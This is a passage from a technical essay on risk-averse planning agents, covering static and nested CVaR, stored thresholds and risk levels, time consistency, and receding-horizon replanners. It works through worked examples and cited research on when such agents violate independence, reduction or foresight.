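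*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) also reports that value overestimates accumulated at the initial state. For an agent that planned one step ahead, they grew almost linearly over 2 million training steps. An agent's forecasts therefore tend to be least accurate at the start, where the argument for independence depends on their accuracy.

Developers have found partial remedies. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) adds penalties that tie together estimates many steps apart. Xu and colleagues let a target extend through a recorded action only if the network's estimated value for that action is at least as high as for several alternatives. Their method averaged 74 percent success across six sets of robot tasks, compared with 49 percent for the best standard method they tried. Smooth, well-behaved problems may need no remedy. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (2026) reports that, on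 a control problem with eight state variables, a network's values stayed within 0.1 percent of the known exact solution across the range tested.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that combines a neural network with search. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The rating should stay the same after a forced move (the only legal one) and after the move the program recommends. In 400,000 positions, the rating changed by more than 0.1 after 0.4 percent of forced moves and 2.6 percent of recommended ones. It changed by more than 0.5 after about 1 in 10,000 forced moves and 3 in 10,000 recommended ones.

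Leela's foresight is thus good but not perfect. In one position from a master-level game, it estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After Black played that move, the estimate fell to 0. Eight times as much search reduced the number of such failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

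## Risk-averse agents that keep a running record

The planner in the last section scores its options again at every node. With CVaR at 0.85, it ends up with a plan worth 235.3 in the example tree and misses one worth 352.9. To find the better plan, an agent must optimize the CVaR of the whole episode as judged at the start. Researchers call this objective static CVaR.

Such an agent needs some memory. Suppose a fair coin first gives it 10,000 or nothing. Either way, it then reaches the node from the example tree, where it can take 3000 for sure or a gamble that pays 4000 with probability 0.8. It has four possible plans.

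| After nothing | After the 10,000 | CVaR at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | Sure | 7117.6 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 7176.5 |
| Sure | Gamble | 7058.8 |
| Gamble | Sure | 7235.3 |

The best plan gambles if the agent has received nothing and plays safe if it has received the 10,000 bonus. Episodes without the bonus all fall in the worst 85 percent, so CVaR counts every outcome of a gamble in them, and gambling is better because its mean is higher. The best 15 percent of episodes, which CVaR leaves out, all include the bonus, so CVaR ignores some of the wins from gambling after the bonus. A policy that sees only the current node must act the same way in both cases, and scores at most 7176.5. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, point out more generally that a risk-averse objective may have no optimal policy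 that depends only on the current state.

An agent could store its whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Two methods instead compress the history into a single extra number.

### A threshold fixed at the start

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published the older method in 2011. It uses a formula that expresses the CVaR of a return X at level a as a maximum:

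CVaR(X) = max over b of [ b − (1/a) × E max(b − X, 0) ]

The expectation is the average shortfall below a threshold b, where episodes that return b or more count as zero. The best b is the return at the upper edge of the worst fraction a of episodes. For "sure" in the example tree, that is 3000. The average shortfall is then 0.75 × 3000 = 2250, and 3000 − 2250/0.85 is 352.9, as before.

The agent also maximizes over policies, and the two maximizations can go in either order. A program can therefore fix b, find the policy with the smallest average shortfall, and repeat for other values of b. Once b is fixed, an episode's score depends only on its total return, so this is an ordinary expected-utility problem. The program can solve it by working backwards from the end of the episode if the state includes the reward collected so far.

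| Threshold b | Shortfall at the node, "sure" | Shortfall at the node, "gamble" | Choice | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 | 0 | 600 | "Sure" | 352.9 |
| 3750 | 750 | 750 | Either | 220.6 |
| 4000 | 1000 | 800 | "Gamble" | 235.3 |

The program chooses a threshold of 3000. The agent still has that threshold when it reaches the node, and the gamble would leave it 600 short on average, so it takes the 3000. Like any resolute chooser, it gains nothing from the trader's lock.

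An uphill search for b can miss the best value. In the example tree, the score has two peaks, and a program that searched uphill from just below 4000 would stop at the lower one and gamble. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) proves that trying every point on a fine enough grid comes as close to the best CVaR as the designer likes. The designer still has to choose where the grid begins and ends, and the paper gives no general rule for that choice.

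The method also requires more computation, because the reward so far can take any value, which gives even a small Markov decision process a continuous and possibly unbounded state space. Many researchers thought this impractical and looked for a more manageable number to store.

### A risk level that changes along the way

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proposed storing a running risk level between 0 and 1. This level is the fraction of episodes passing through the current state that are among the worst cases of the whole problem.

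Under "sure" in the example tree, the worst 85 points of probability include all 75 points that end in zero and 10 of the 25 that reach the node. The level therefore falls from 0.85 to 10/25 = 0.4 when the agent reaches the node. At level 0.4, "sure" is worth 3000 and the gamble is worth 2000, because the gamble's worst 40 percent consists of 20 points of zero and 20 points of 4000. The agent takes the 3000, as it planned.

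The calculation behind this is another formula for CVaR, which Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved for a fixed policy. If chance leads to state s with probability p(s), then

CVaR at level a = min over weights w of Σ w(s) × [ CVaR from s at level a·w(s)/p(s) ]

The weights add up to 1, and none may exceed p(s)/a. Each weight is a state's share of the worst cases, and the formula takes a minimum because the worst cases are the ones with the lowest average. In the example tree, the node's weight is 0.10/0.85, or about 0.118, and 3000 × 0.10/0.85 is again about 352.9.

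Chow and colleagues used the formula to build a planner that works backwards to find the best action for every combination of state and level. Because the level is bounded, the same grid suits any problem, and a single calculation seemed to give the best plan for every starting level. Many other researchers adopted the planner. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, used it to estimate the water levels from which a two-tank stormwater system can operate safely. Hau and colleagues also list an application to motion planning for automated vehicles.

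### When the running level misleads

In 2023 Hau and colleagues showed that this planner can go wrong however fine its grid. In their counterexample, the starting level is 0.5 and a fair coin flip leads to either a state that pays 10 or a state with two actions. One action pays 0. The other pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 otherwise. Always taking the 0 has a CVaR of 0, and always taking the risk has a CVaR of −14. The planner calculates a value of 4 for the best plan, which is higher than either plan achieves.

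Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the error with a related example in which it leads to a bad choice. The starting level is again 0.5. A fair coin sends the agent either to a state that pays 200 or to a decision state with three actions:

- The safe action pays 0. The worst half of all episodes then consists of zeros, so the plan has a CVaR of 0.
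- The medium action pays 400 or loses 100, with equal odds. The worst half then contains 25 points of −100 and 25 points of 200, so the plan has a CVaR of 50, the best available.
- The bold action is best only for agents that start at a level of about 0.69 or higher.

The planner chooses the safe action and values that plan at 100.

Valuing the safe plan correctly would require putting all the weight on the decision state, because the worst half of the episodes all pass through it. That weight corresponds to a running level of 1. But the planner's table lists the safe action only for levels up to 0.5, and above that it lists the bold action, which is worth more there. Increasing the weight on the decision state past that point therefore changes the action and raises the value. As a result, the minimum is at equal weights, which correspond to a level of 0.5 and give the average of 0 and 200.

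In an actual episode, the agent always reaches the decision state with a level of 0.5 and takes the safe action. The weights only pick out the worst cases from a fixed set of episodes, so they can't change what the agent does in those episodes, but the calculation lets the action depend on the weights.

Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated value is never below the true CVaR of the plan. The two are equal exactly when every history can be assigned a level that fits the true worst cases, the transition probabilities and the policy's own choices. In the example, the worst cases require a level of 1 at the decision state and the safe action requires a level of at most 0.5, so no such assignment exists. A policy that ignores the level can't cause this conflict, so the formula evaluates it correctly. The overestimate becomes a problem when a program searches for the policy with the highest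 calculated value, because the search favours overvalued policies.

The error matters for the premises of the argument for independence. A program that acted on its figure of 100 would turn down a sure 60 to play, although no plan in the problem is worth more than 50 by its own objective. It would pass a test of reduction, which contains no decision nodes. But it lacks foresight, because the 100 depends on the agent taking the bold action in cases where it will take the safe one. Trained networks forecast inaccurately because their data and training are limited, but this error remains even when the program has the exact probabilities.

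A single table also can't serve all starting levels, although Chow and colleagues had hoped it could. Under the best plans for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the agent reaches the decision state with the same running level, 0.5, but should then take the safe, medium and bold action respectively, so the state and running level aren't enough to determine the best action. A threshold does separate the first two cases, since the best b is 0 for a starting level of 0.25 and 200 for 0.5.

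Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting level. They also show that, in their example, a policy based on a running level can follow the right plan. This policy takes the medium action at levels of 0.5 and above and the safe action below 0.5, and the formula correctly calculates its value as 50. It is an open question whether every problem has a policy of this kind that the formula values correctly.

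The planner does work for some objectives. Hau and colleagues prove that a running level is enough to optimize a quantile, such as the median. The corresponding formula for quantiles takes a maximum over the weights, which can be swapped with the maximum over actions. CVaR would require swapping a maximum with a minimum, which can change the result.

### How far a record of past reward goes

Ávila Pires and colleagues returned to the older approach and asked which objectives it can handle. They start from a planner that passes back whole return distributions, like the one Marthe and colleagues studied, and add a running total called the stock. Without discounting, the stock is a starting value plus all the reward so far. With discounting, the program also divides the stock by the discount factor at each step to keep it on the same scale as future rewards.

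Marthe and colleagues found that without a record the planner needs two conditions, independence and the translation property, and that only the mean and exponential utility satisfy both. The stock removes the need for the translation property, because the planner can now score the full total at every node, but independence is still required. Ávila Pires and colleagues call their version of independence "indifference to mixtures". It says that if one set of lotteries is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when chance picks the starting point. They prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient in finite-length episodes without discounting.

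| Objective | Best plan without a record | Best plan with a record of past reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, exponential utility | Yes | Yes |
| Square root of total return | No | Yes |
| 1 if a negative return is impossible, otherwise 0 | No | Yes |
| CVaR, median | No | Only with a threshold fixed at the start |

With discounting, multiplying all outcomes by the discount factor must not reverse a ranking either. For episodes without a fixed end, the proof also requires that small changes in the returns change the score at most proportionally. Ávila Pires and colleagues don't know whether this last condition is necessary, but they give an example in which the planner fails with an objective that changes abruptly. Suppose an agent can collect 1 now or wait, and its objective is the probability of a positive return. Waiting one step doesn't lower that probability, because the agent can still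 collect the reward later. Waiting and collecting therefore tie at every step, and an agent that always breaks the tie by waiting never collects anything.

The third objective in the table is not an expected utility. It ranks a sure 0 above a sure −1, but once either is mixed with a further chance of −1, it ranks them equally because both could then produce a loss. This violates full independence without reversing a preference. An agent can therefore depart from expected utility and still plan backwards without conflict, provided that mixing only turns some of its preferences into ties and never reverses them. This matches the distinction Gustafsson draws between the weakest form of independence, which Hammond's proof establishes, and the stronger forms.

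Preferences under CVaR reverse outright, so tracking the stock alone doesn't help. Ávila Pires and colleagues follow Bäuerle and Ott in choosing a threshold b first. They start the stock at −b and have the agent maximize the average final stock, counting any value above zero as zero.

They also built a neural network agent that takes the stock as an extra input and tested it in small grids. In the CVaR experiment, the agent could walk to a safe exit or cross cells with random penalties to reach an exit with a larger reward. They trained it 30 times and ran each trained network at several risk levels, changing only the starting stock. At low levels the agent went to the safe exit, and as the level rose it took the risky one more often.

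Some episodes ended with a return of zero, which is a bad result at any level. The researchers attribute this to errors in the network's estimates. If every action appears to reach the threshold, the actions tie and the agent picks one at random. Meanwhile, discounting makes the negative stock grow until the agent can no longer reach the threshold.

In the video game Pong, the same kind of agent tried to finish with a specified score difference, measured as a discounted return. For six targets between −4 and 2, its average was within 0.23 of the target. For a target of 4, it reached only 2.26, probably because the training data contained too few such games. Training succeeded only after the researchers replaced the stocks in the stored games with random values, so that the network was trained on each situation with many different targets.

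### What counts as the state

In the example tree, an agent with a threshold or a running level behaves like a resolute chooser. It plans "sure", declines the lock and takes the 3000. But most engineers would describe it as an agent with a richer state, which would make it history-independent.

There is a good case for that description, because in planning theory a state is whatever information makes the rest of the past irrelevant. Two visits to the node with different stored numbers are therefore visits to different states, and the agent always acts the same way in the same state. Once it has fixed b at 3000, it is an expected-utility maximizer that doesn't value returns above 3000 and ranks its options only by the totals it can still reach. Chapman and colleagues similarly write that the current state and the current level together summarize the history.

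Yet the same passage describes these policies as optimal under a "precommitment" to a rule for updating the level. Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use the same term for strategies that are optimal only when judged from the start and that the agent can't revise later. And if a designer may put anything into the state, every agent is history-independent, because the state could contain its entire history. Describing outcomes too finely also makes the premise trivially true.

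A better test is to check what each stored number records. The past can matter as evidence, as reward that counts towards the total, as a branch that did not happen, or as a sunk cost. The chances in the example tree are known, so the past does not matter as evidence there. To separate the other three, we can replace the 0 on the other branch with 10,000, have the program plan again, and see which stored numbers have changed when the agent reaches the node.

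| Stored number | Other branch pays 0 | Other branch pays 10,000 | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | 0 | 0 | Part of the outcome |
| Threshold b | 3000 | 10,000 | The branch that did not happen |
| Running risk level | 0.4 | 1 | The branch that did not happen |
| Stock (reward so far minus b) | −3000 | −10,000 | Both |

Keeping a record of the reward so far is harmless. It also doesn't make the agent sensitive to sunk costs, because the agent uses the record only to work out final totals.

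The agent can still obtain the same things, but the other three numbers change, and its choice changes with them. With b at 10,000, "sure" leaves the agent 7000 short and the gamble leaves it only 6800 short on average, so it gambles. At a running level of 1, it compares the means and also gambles. Both methods therefore violate history-independence in Hammond's sense.

A defender of the richer state could point out that a threshold need not come from other branches. A firm that owes 3000 at the end of the month may care only about not falling short of it. Its program would store the same 3000 as the CVaR agent and act the same way at the node. But the debt would still be 3000 if the other branch paid 10,000, and the firm's program would still take the sure 3000. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them from the node onwards, but only the firm's program is history-independent, because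 the CVaR agent's threshold comes from the other branches.

A better record could not avoid the breach. Suppose an objective ranks A above B but ranks a mixture of B and C above the same mixture of A and C. The best plan then takes A when the agent faces only the choice between A and B, and takes B when that choice comes after a gamble that could have yielded C but didn't. In both cases the agent has the same options left and has collected nothing. To follow the best plan in both cases, it must store something that differs between them, and only information about C and its probability can differ. An agent that always carries out the best plan for such an objective must therefore let branches that can no longer occur affect its choices, even if its designer counts that information as part of the state.

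One experiment by Ávila Pires and colleagues shows the effect in a trained agent. Its objective was the average return over the best 1 percent of cases, the opposite of CVaR. The riskiest path had three cells that each gave a reward of 1.5 half the time, so the highest possible return was about 4.5, and the agent started with a target of at least 4. If the first cell yielded nothing, the target was out of reach, so every action scored zero and the agent moved at random. The other two risky cells could still have yielded 3 in total, and an agent applying the same objective afresh would have chosen them, but this agent was indifferent because its target made sense only while 4.5 was possible. The researchers calculated that such random moves should lead to a return of zero in about 3 percent of episodes, and they observed about that many.

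The threshold agent satisfies reduction because it scores only final totals, and it satisfies foresight to the extent that its estimates are accurate, but it violates history-independence. The argument that violating independence leads to self-defeating choices therefore fails for this agent, and McClennen was right that an agent can violate independence and still carry out its plan. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice still partly applies, because the agent keeps to its plan by replacing the preferences it started with. At the node it ranks the options by their shortfall below 3000 instead of by CVaR. An engineer who cares only about the distribution of whole episodes may not mind this, but a user who takes over at the node and is as risk-averse as the agent was at the start may well want the gamble.

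The agent's resoluteness also depends entirely on the stored number. If the program restarts at the node and chooses a new threshold from what is left, the threshold will be 4000 instead of 3000, and the agent will take the gamble, as a naive chooser would.

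## Agents that apply a risk measure at every step

A designer can change the objective so that the agent no longer depends on a stored number. The program applies conditional value at risk (CVaR) to the last stage alone, treats the result as a sure payment in place of that stage, and repeats this for each earlier stage, working backward. Researchers call this nested or dynamic CVaR. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed the general method in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009).

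In the example tree, with CVaR at 0.85, the gamble is worth 3058.8 at the decision node. At the start, the program treats "gamble" as a 0.25 chance of 3058.8, which is worth 0.10 × 3058.8 / 0.85 = 359.9. "Sure" is still worth 352.9. The agent plans to gamble, gambles if it reaches the node, and would turn down the trader's lock even if it were free.

If the agent instead chooses between a single draw with a 0.25 chance of 3000 and one with a 0.20 chance of 4000, there is only one stage, so the agent applies ordinary CVaR.

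| What the agent evaluates | 3000 option | 4000 option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options at the node | 3000 | 3058.8 | Gamble |
| The two-stage plans at the start | 352.9 | 359.9 | Gamble |
| One draw with the same final odds | 352.9 | 235.3 | Sure |

The agent gambles in the tree but picks the safer option when a single draw offers the same odds, so it violates reduction. Like the planner that passes back whole return distributions, it satisfies history-independence, and also foresight if its model of the process is right.

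The gap between 359.9 and 235.3 comes from the risk level each agent uses at the node. An agent that optimizes the CVaR of the whole episode reaches the node with a running level of 0.4, at which the gamble is worth only 2000. The nested agent applies 0.85 again, so it is bolder than the whole-episode agent at this node, but it can be far more cautious elsewhere.

### Why consistency leads to nesting

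Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, define time consistency as a condition on valuations. Put in terms of rewards, the condition is that if two streams pay the same now, and the first is worth at least as much as the second from the next step on, then the first is worth at least as much now. They restate Ruszczyński's theorem that only nested valuations satisfy this condition, given three mild assumptions: a stream of zeros is worth zero, raising rewards never lowers the value, and a known present reward adds exactly its own amount to the value.

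If a future has value v at the next step, it is worth the same at that step as a future that gives a reward of v then and nothing afterwards. Time consistency, applied in both directions, makes the two equally good now. Today's valuation can therefore depend on the future only through v.

Economists had reached the same structure from preferences. *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal, 1990) studies lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. Under its compound independence axiom, exchanging one ticket for a better one improves the whole lottery. Reduction turns this into the ordinary independence axiom, so the two axioms and continuity together imply expected utility. Compound independence or reduction alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries. A designer can therefore start from CVaR, or almost any other attitude to a single draw, and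 get a consistent agent by nesting it.

Nested measures rarely satisfy reduction as well. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, cite a result that the mean and the worst case are the only coherent risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of outcomes and equal their own nested versions. Coherent risk measures are a standard class that includes CVaR. Segal's theorem does not apply to the worst case because the worst case is not continuous. Exponential utility also equals its nested version, but it is not coherent, since doubling every payoff does not double its value.

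Time consistency is a weak requirement if a designer may choose any risk measure for the later stages. Shapiro and Li construct risk measures that make almost any policy time consistent. They require only that there is no step at which another policy has lower costs in every outcome. Their measures score each other policy by its extra cost in outcomes where the given policy does no worse, so the given policy always scores zero and no other policy scores better. As they point out, such measures depend on the policy itself. Nested CVaR is less arbitrary because it applies one rule at every node.

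Even so, some plans that are optimal at the start do not stay optimal. CVaR at 0.85 ignores the best 15 percent of cases, so if the agent reaches a very favourable node with probability 0.1, its action there may not affect its valuation at the start. A program that works backwards avoids the problem by choosing the best action at that node anyway.

### Three agents with the same risk level

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares nested CVaR with two alternatives. A "precommitted" agent optimizes the CVaR of the whole episode from the start. Like the nested agent, a "fixed" agent applies the same risk level at every node, but it applies that level to the whole distribution of later outcomes.

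In their first example, the CVaR level is 0.1. Going left at the start gives a certain reward of −4. Going right gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice. At that choice, going right gives a certain reward of 0, while going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. Evaluated from the start, the plan to go right and then left has a CVaR of 0.7, compared with 0 for going right twice. At the second choice, however, left has a CVaR of −2 and right has a CVaR of 0. The agent that keeps its level fixed at 0.1 therefore plans to go left at the second choice but goes right when it gets there. The precommitted agent raises its level to 1 at the second choice and goes left as planned.

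In a variant of the example, each action at the second choice also carries a 0.1 chance of entering a further state. That state leads with probability 0.1 to a last state, where the agent loses 5 with probability 0.1. From the start, the chance of losing 5 is one in 10,000, which hardly affects the other two agents. But the nested agent values the last state at −5, because the loss makes up the entire worst 10 percent of outcomes there. The same reasoning at each earlier state carries the −5 back to the start, so the agent chooses the sure loss of 4.

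The three policies differ further in a gridworld, a small map that an agent crosses square by square. The agent starts in the top left corner. It receives a reward of 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. Any move can push the agent down a row, and moves to the right do so twice as often as moves to the left. Gagne and Dayan calculated the best policies at a level of 0.18.

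| Agent | In the top row | After slipping down |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Heads right for the goal | Keeps heading right, even in the bottom row |
| Fixed | Heads right for the goal | Turns left and tries to quit |
| Nested | Turns left and quits at once | Turns left |

If the precommitted agent had started in the bottom row at the same risk level, it would have gone left. When it reaches that row from the original start, it takes the risk because those states already belong to the bad cases of the original problem. At much higher or lower risk levels, the three agents behave more alike, either all pursuing the goal or all quitting.

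Gagne and Dayan also reanalysed a human experiment, the two-step task. In each of 200 trials, participants chose between two options. Each option led to one of two further pairs of options, one with 70 percent probability and the other with 30 percent. The second choice gave a reward or nothing, with odds that drifted slowly. More than 2000 people took part, and the analysis covered the 792 who responded on every trial. A model with CVaR fitted slightly better on average than one using the mean, but it was the better model for only 40.2 percent of people. Many of these people had estimated CVaR levels below 0.2, which means strong risk aversion. The data do not show which form of CVaR people use, because all three forms gave equivalent results in such a simple task. To distinguish them, Gagne and Dayan suggest a gridworld experiment in which people can buy insurance against slipping at the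 outset, much like the trader's lock.

### The same uncertainty in more steps

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives a simpler example of how nesting compounds risk aversion. Two fair coin flips lead to four equally likely costs, the two highest being 2 and 4. At a level of 0.5, the CVaR of the total cost is the average of the worse half of the cases, which is 3. Nested CVaR counts only the worse outcome of each flip, so it equals 4, the cost when both flips go badly. Rigter concludes that the nested objective can be much more conservative and is harder to interpret, although its best policy needs no memory of the past.

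The number of steps is often a modelling choice. Suppose a trading program considers holding a position for an eight-hour day. The day's gain is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 100, and gains in separate periods of the day are independent. The CVaR of a normal gain at level 0.85 is the mean minus 0.274 standard deviations. If the designer divides the day into n equal steps, each step's gain has a standard deviation of 100/√n, so the program deducts 27.4/√n at each step and 27.4 × √n over the day.

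| Time step | Number of steps | Nested CVaR of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 | 22.6 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 11.2 |
| 2 hours | 4 | −4.9 |
| 1 hour | 8 | −27.6 |
| 1 minute | 480 | −551.0 |

The program takes the position if the designer divides the day into halves but refuses it if the designer uses two-hour steps. The investment is the same in both cases, and the program makes no decisions during the day. A change made for engineering reasons, such as reading a price feed more often, can therefore make the agent much more cautious.

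Splitting can also make it bolder. All the lotteries below give a 0.20 chance of 4000 and otherwise nothing.

| How the agent learns the result | Nested CVaR at 0.85 |
|---|---|
| One draw | 235.3 |
| A 0.25 chance, then a 0.8 chance | 359.9 |
| Two equal hurdles, each with a 0.447 chance | 489.1 |
| Very many equal hurdles | Close to 602.2 |
| The odds of winning move up or down 5 points at a time, with equal chances, until they reach 0 or 100 percent | 10.1 |

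With hurdles, most steps pass without incident and each failure ends the episode. The program multiplies each small chance of failure by only 1/0.85, so it penalizes the hurdles less than the single draw. When the odds drift, every step is equally likely to bring good or bad news, and the program raises the chance of bad news from 50% to about 59%. Over many steps, this makes winning look almost impossible. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, proves a general result of this kind. For a broad class of recursive preferences, any one-stage lottery can be split into many stages, with the same final odds, so that the agent values it almost as low as the worst prize.

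A designer who shortens the time step could try adjusting the risk level to compensate. For the trading program, a level of about 0.93 with two-hour steps restores the original 22.6. But splitting had already raised the value of the long shot with hurdles, and a higher level raises it further. No single adjustment works for both, so the designer has to treat the time step as part of the objective.

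### Is it a mistake to care about the stages?

The nested agent avoids the Independence Money Pump, but a trader can still profit from its violation of reduction. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 4000 if a number drawn between 1 and 100 is 20 or less. For a fee of 100, the trader offers to announce first whether the number is 25 or less, and then the number itself. The agent values the ticket at 235.3 with one announcement and at 259.9 with two, even after subtracting the fee. It therefore pays, and whatever the number is, it ends up 100 poorer than if it had refused. The trader can't profit by repeating the trade, because the agent would demand about 125 to return to a single announcement, which is more than the fee.

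Whether this counts as exploitation depends on whether the agent bought anything of value. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for a person who distinguishes lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. In their recursion, utility at each date is a function of present consumption and the expected utility of what follows, and the function's shape determines whether the person prefers to find out early or late. On this view, someone who pays for earlier news gets what they wanted. Segal gives a more empirical defence, that people do not always obey reduction but do seem to satisfy compound independence.

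Nested CVaR is closer to Segal's model. Without discounting, it assigns the same value to a single draw whether the draw comes early or late, and only the division into stages matters. Dillenberger describes a student who is anxious for an exam grade but would rather wait for it than hear the marks question by question. Similarly, the trading program at level 0.85 would pay up to about 50 to receive the day's result once instead of hourly. In an experiment Dillenberger describes, all participants committed a fixed sum for three periods, and those who expected a report after every draw invested less than those who expected to hear only the final result.

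The nested agent is a poor model of people in another respect. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiment with the same amounts as the example tree, 80 percent chose the sure 3000 over the gamble, and 65 percent then chose the 0.20 chance of 4000 over the 0.25 chance of 3000. The nested agent makes the opposite choice both times. Dillenberger proves that an agent with recursive preferences always prefers to learn everything at once if and only if it satisfies negative certainty independence, which requires that mixing a gamble and a sure sum with a third lottery never reverses a preference for the gamble. The nested agent violates this condition, so it must prefer to have some lotteries in stages, including the gamble in the example tree.

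Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) criticize a widely used version of the economists' Kreps-Porteus model in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*. They report a calculation that consumers in this model would give up about 30 percent of their lifetime consumption to resolve all risk early, even though they couldn't use the information. They also cite an experiment in which roughly 40 percent of subjects were indifferent to when risk was resolved. Kubler and colleagues prefer a model in which consumers are always indifferent to this timing but not always consistent over time. They show that, in a standard savings problem, the model's plans are consistent under certain conditions on asset returns, and that moderate departures from these conditions often cost the consumer little. An agent that faces only suitable problems may therefore be both indifferent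 to timing and consistent over time.

Staged preferences are harder to defend for a program than for a person. A person may suffer while waiting, or may plan better after early news. An hourly report is useful to a trading program only if the program can act on it, and the designer can represent any available action as a decision node. If a bad hour could force the firm to close the account, that loss belongs in the payoffs. When the designer cares only about the final total, an extra deduction for every time step is a drawback of the method.

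With nesting, a user who takes over at any node will endorse the agent's choice if they share its one-step attitude to risk and its time step. The program can also restart without a record of the past and continue as before. In safety applications, these advantages may outweigh a distorted valuation, provided someone has checked how the agent's behaviour changes with the time step.

### Learning with nested measures

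Many designers adopt nested objectives because a program can compute them. *Practicality of Nested Risk Measures for Dynamic Electric Vehicle Charging* (2016) used one that combined the mean with CVaR at each step, as a surrogate for an objective that was too hard to optimize directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) built a learning method on Ruszczyński's recursion, using a broader class of one-step measures.

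Yu and Shen (2023), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, adapted deep Q-learning to a related objective. They score each step's reward by a mixture of its mean and its CVaR, and average those scores over the possible histories. The agent chooses a CVaR threshold as part of each action, which turns the task into an ordinary problem of maximizing expected reward. The method reduced the variance of the results on two small test problems. Yu and Shen prove that their objective is time consistent, but the agent can still breach history-independence between steps. It sets the threshold for a reward before the preceding chance event and must remember it afterwards, so the threshold can reflect branches that did not occur.

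A single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of a mean but generally not of a risk measure. Ruszczyński and Zhang therefore draw a small batch of N possible next states and use the expected value of the worst one, which a program can estimate from the batch without bias. The agent needs no threshold from an earlier step.

This measure also violates reduction, as a counterexample in Dillenberger's paper shows. When N is 2, a ticket that pays 2 with probability 0.707 and otherwise nothing is worth 1. A two-stage lottery with an even chance of that ticket or a sure 1 is therefore also worth 1. A single draw with the same final odds is worth only 0.853.

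Short time steps can also make learning slower. Ruszczyński and Zhang prove a bound on their method's regret, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best one during training. For an episode of H steps and batches of size N, the bound contains the factor N to the power H − 1. With batches of two, that factor is 128 for 8 steps and 524,288 for 20. The bound may be loose for a particular problem, but they cite a proof that, for exponential utility, exponential growth with the number of steps is unavoidable in general.

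## Agents that replan or look only a few steps ahead

The agents described so far settle how they will act at later nodes before they act at the first one. Many robots and industrial controllers instead plan over a fixed number of steps, take the first action of the best plan, discard the rest and plan again from the state they reach. Engineers call this receding-horizon control, or model predictive control. Replanning lets a controller correct for a gust of wind or an error in its model, but the agent isn't committed to the later steps of its plan.

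Suppose a replanner sees the whole example tree and scores complete plans by CVaR at 0.85. At the start it plans "sure", but if it reaches the node, it scores the options again and gambles. It is a naive chooser, and its mistake is to compare plans at the start as if it could fix the later action then. A longer horizon would not help, because its horizon already covers the tree.

The replanner satisfies history-independence, because each new calculation includes only what can still happen. It also satisfies reduction, because it evaluates each plan by its final odds. It violates only foresight. Like any naive chooser, it turns down the lock but will pay the trader who swaps its holding back and forth.

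Some control engineers accept this inconsistency. *Risk-averse risk-constrained optimal control* (2019) describes controllers that solve a risk-averse problem at every instant and apply only the first action. It notes that their policies may be time-inconsistent but that this does not make the controlled system unstable. However, stability is a weaker goal than doing well by the agent's own objective. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (2015) warns that inconsistent risk measures can lead to undesirable behaviour, and it requires consistent ones. A replanner that uses nested CVaR, which is consistent, regains foresight but violates reduction.

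How much foresight helps depends on the agent's other options. Without the lock, the naive and sophisticated CVaR agents both end up with the plan worth 235.3. In *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), foresight helps even without a lock. The controller's target moves with its current state. The naive version treats the target as fixed each time it replans, and applies more control early on. The sophisticated version accounts for the movement, and its expected cost, judged from the start, is always lower. The gap widens as the penalty for missing the target grows.

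### A prize the agent never collects

Looking only a few steps ahead can also fail when there is no risk. Suppose a prize is worth 1 at the first step and grows by 1 at every step until the agent collects it, with no deadline. The agent adds up the reward from the current step and the next one and ignores everything later. At step 1, it can collect 1 now or wait and collect 2, so it waits. At step 2, it can collect 2 now or wait and collect 3, so it waits again. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects the prize.

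The agent's preferences at any single step satisfy independence. The inconsistency comes from its planning window, which moves forward and adds a new step each time. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes this kind of inconsistency as bad planning, because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions.

The example is slightly unfair, because an agent that looked infinitely far ahead without discounting would have no best plan either, since it could always do better by collecting later. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses prizes of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which never reach 1. The agent with the two-step window still postpones forever and gets nothing, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 waits twice and takes 3/4.

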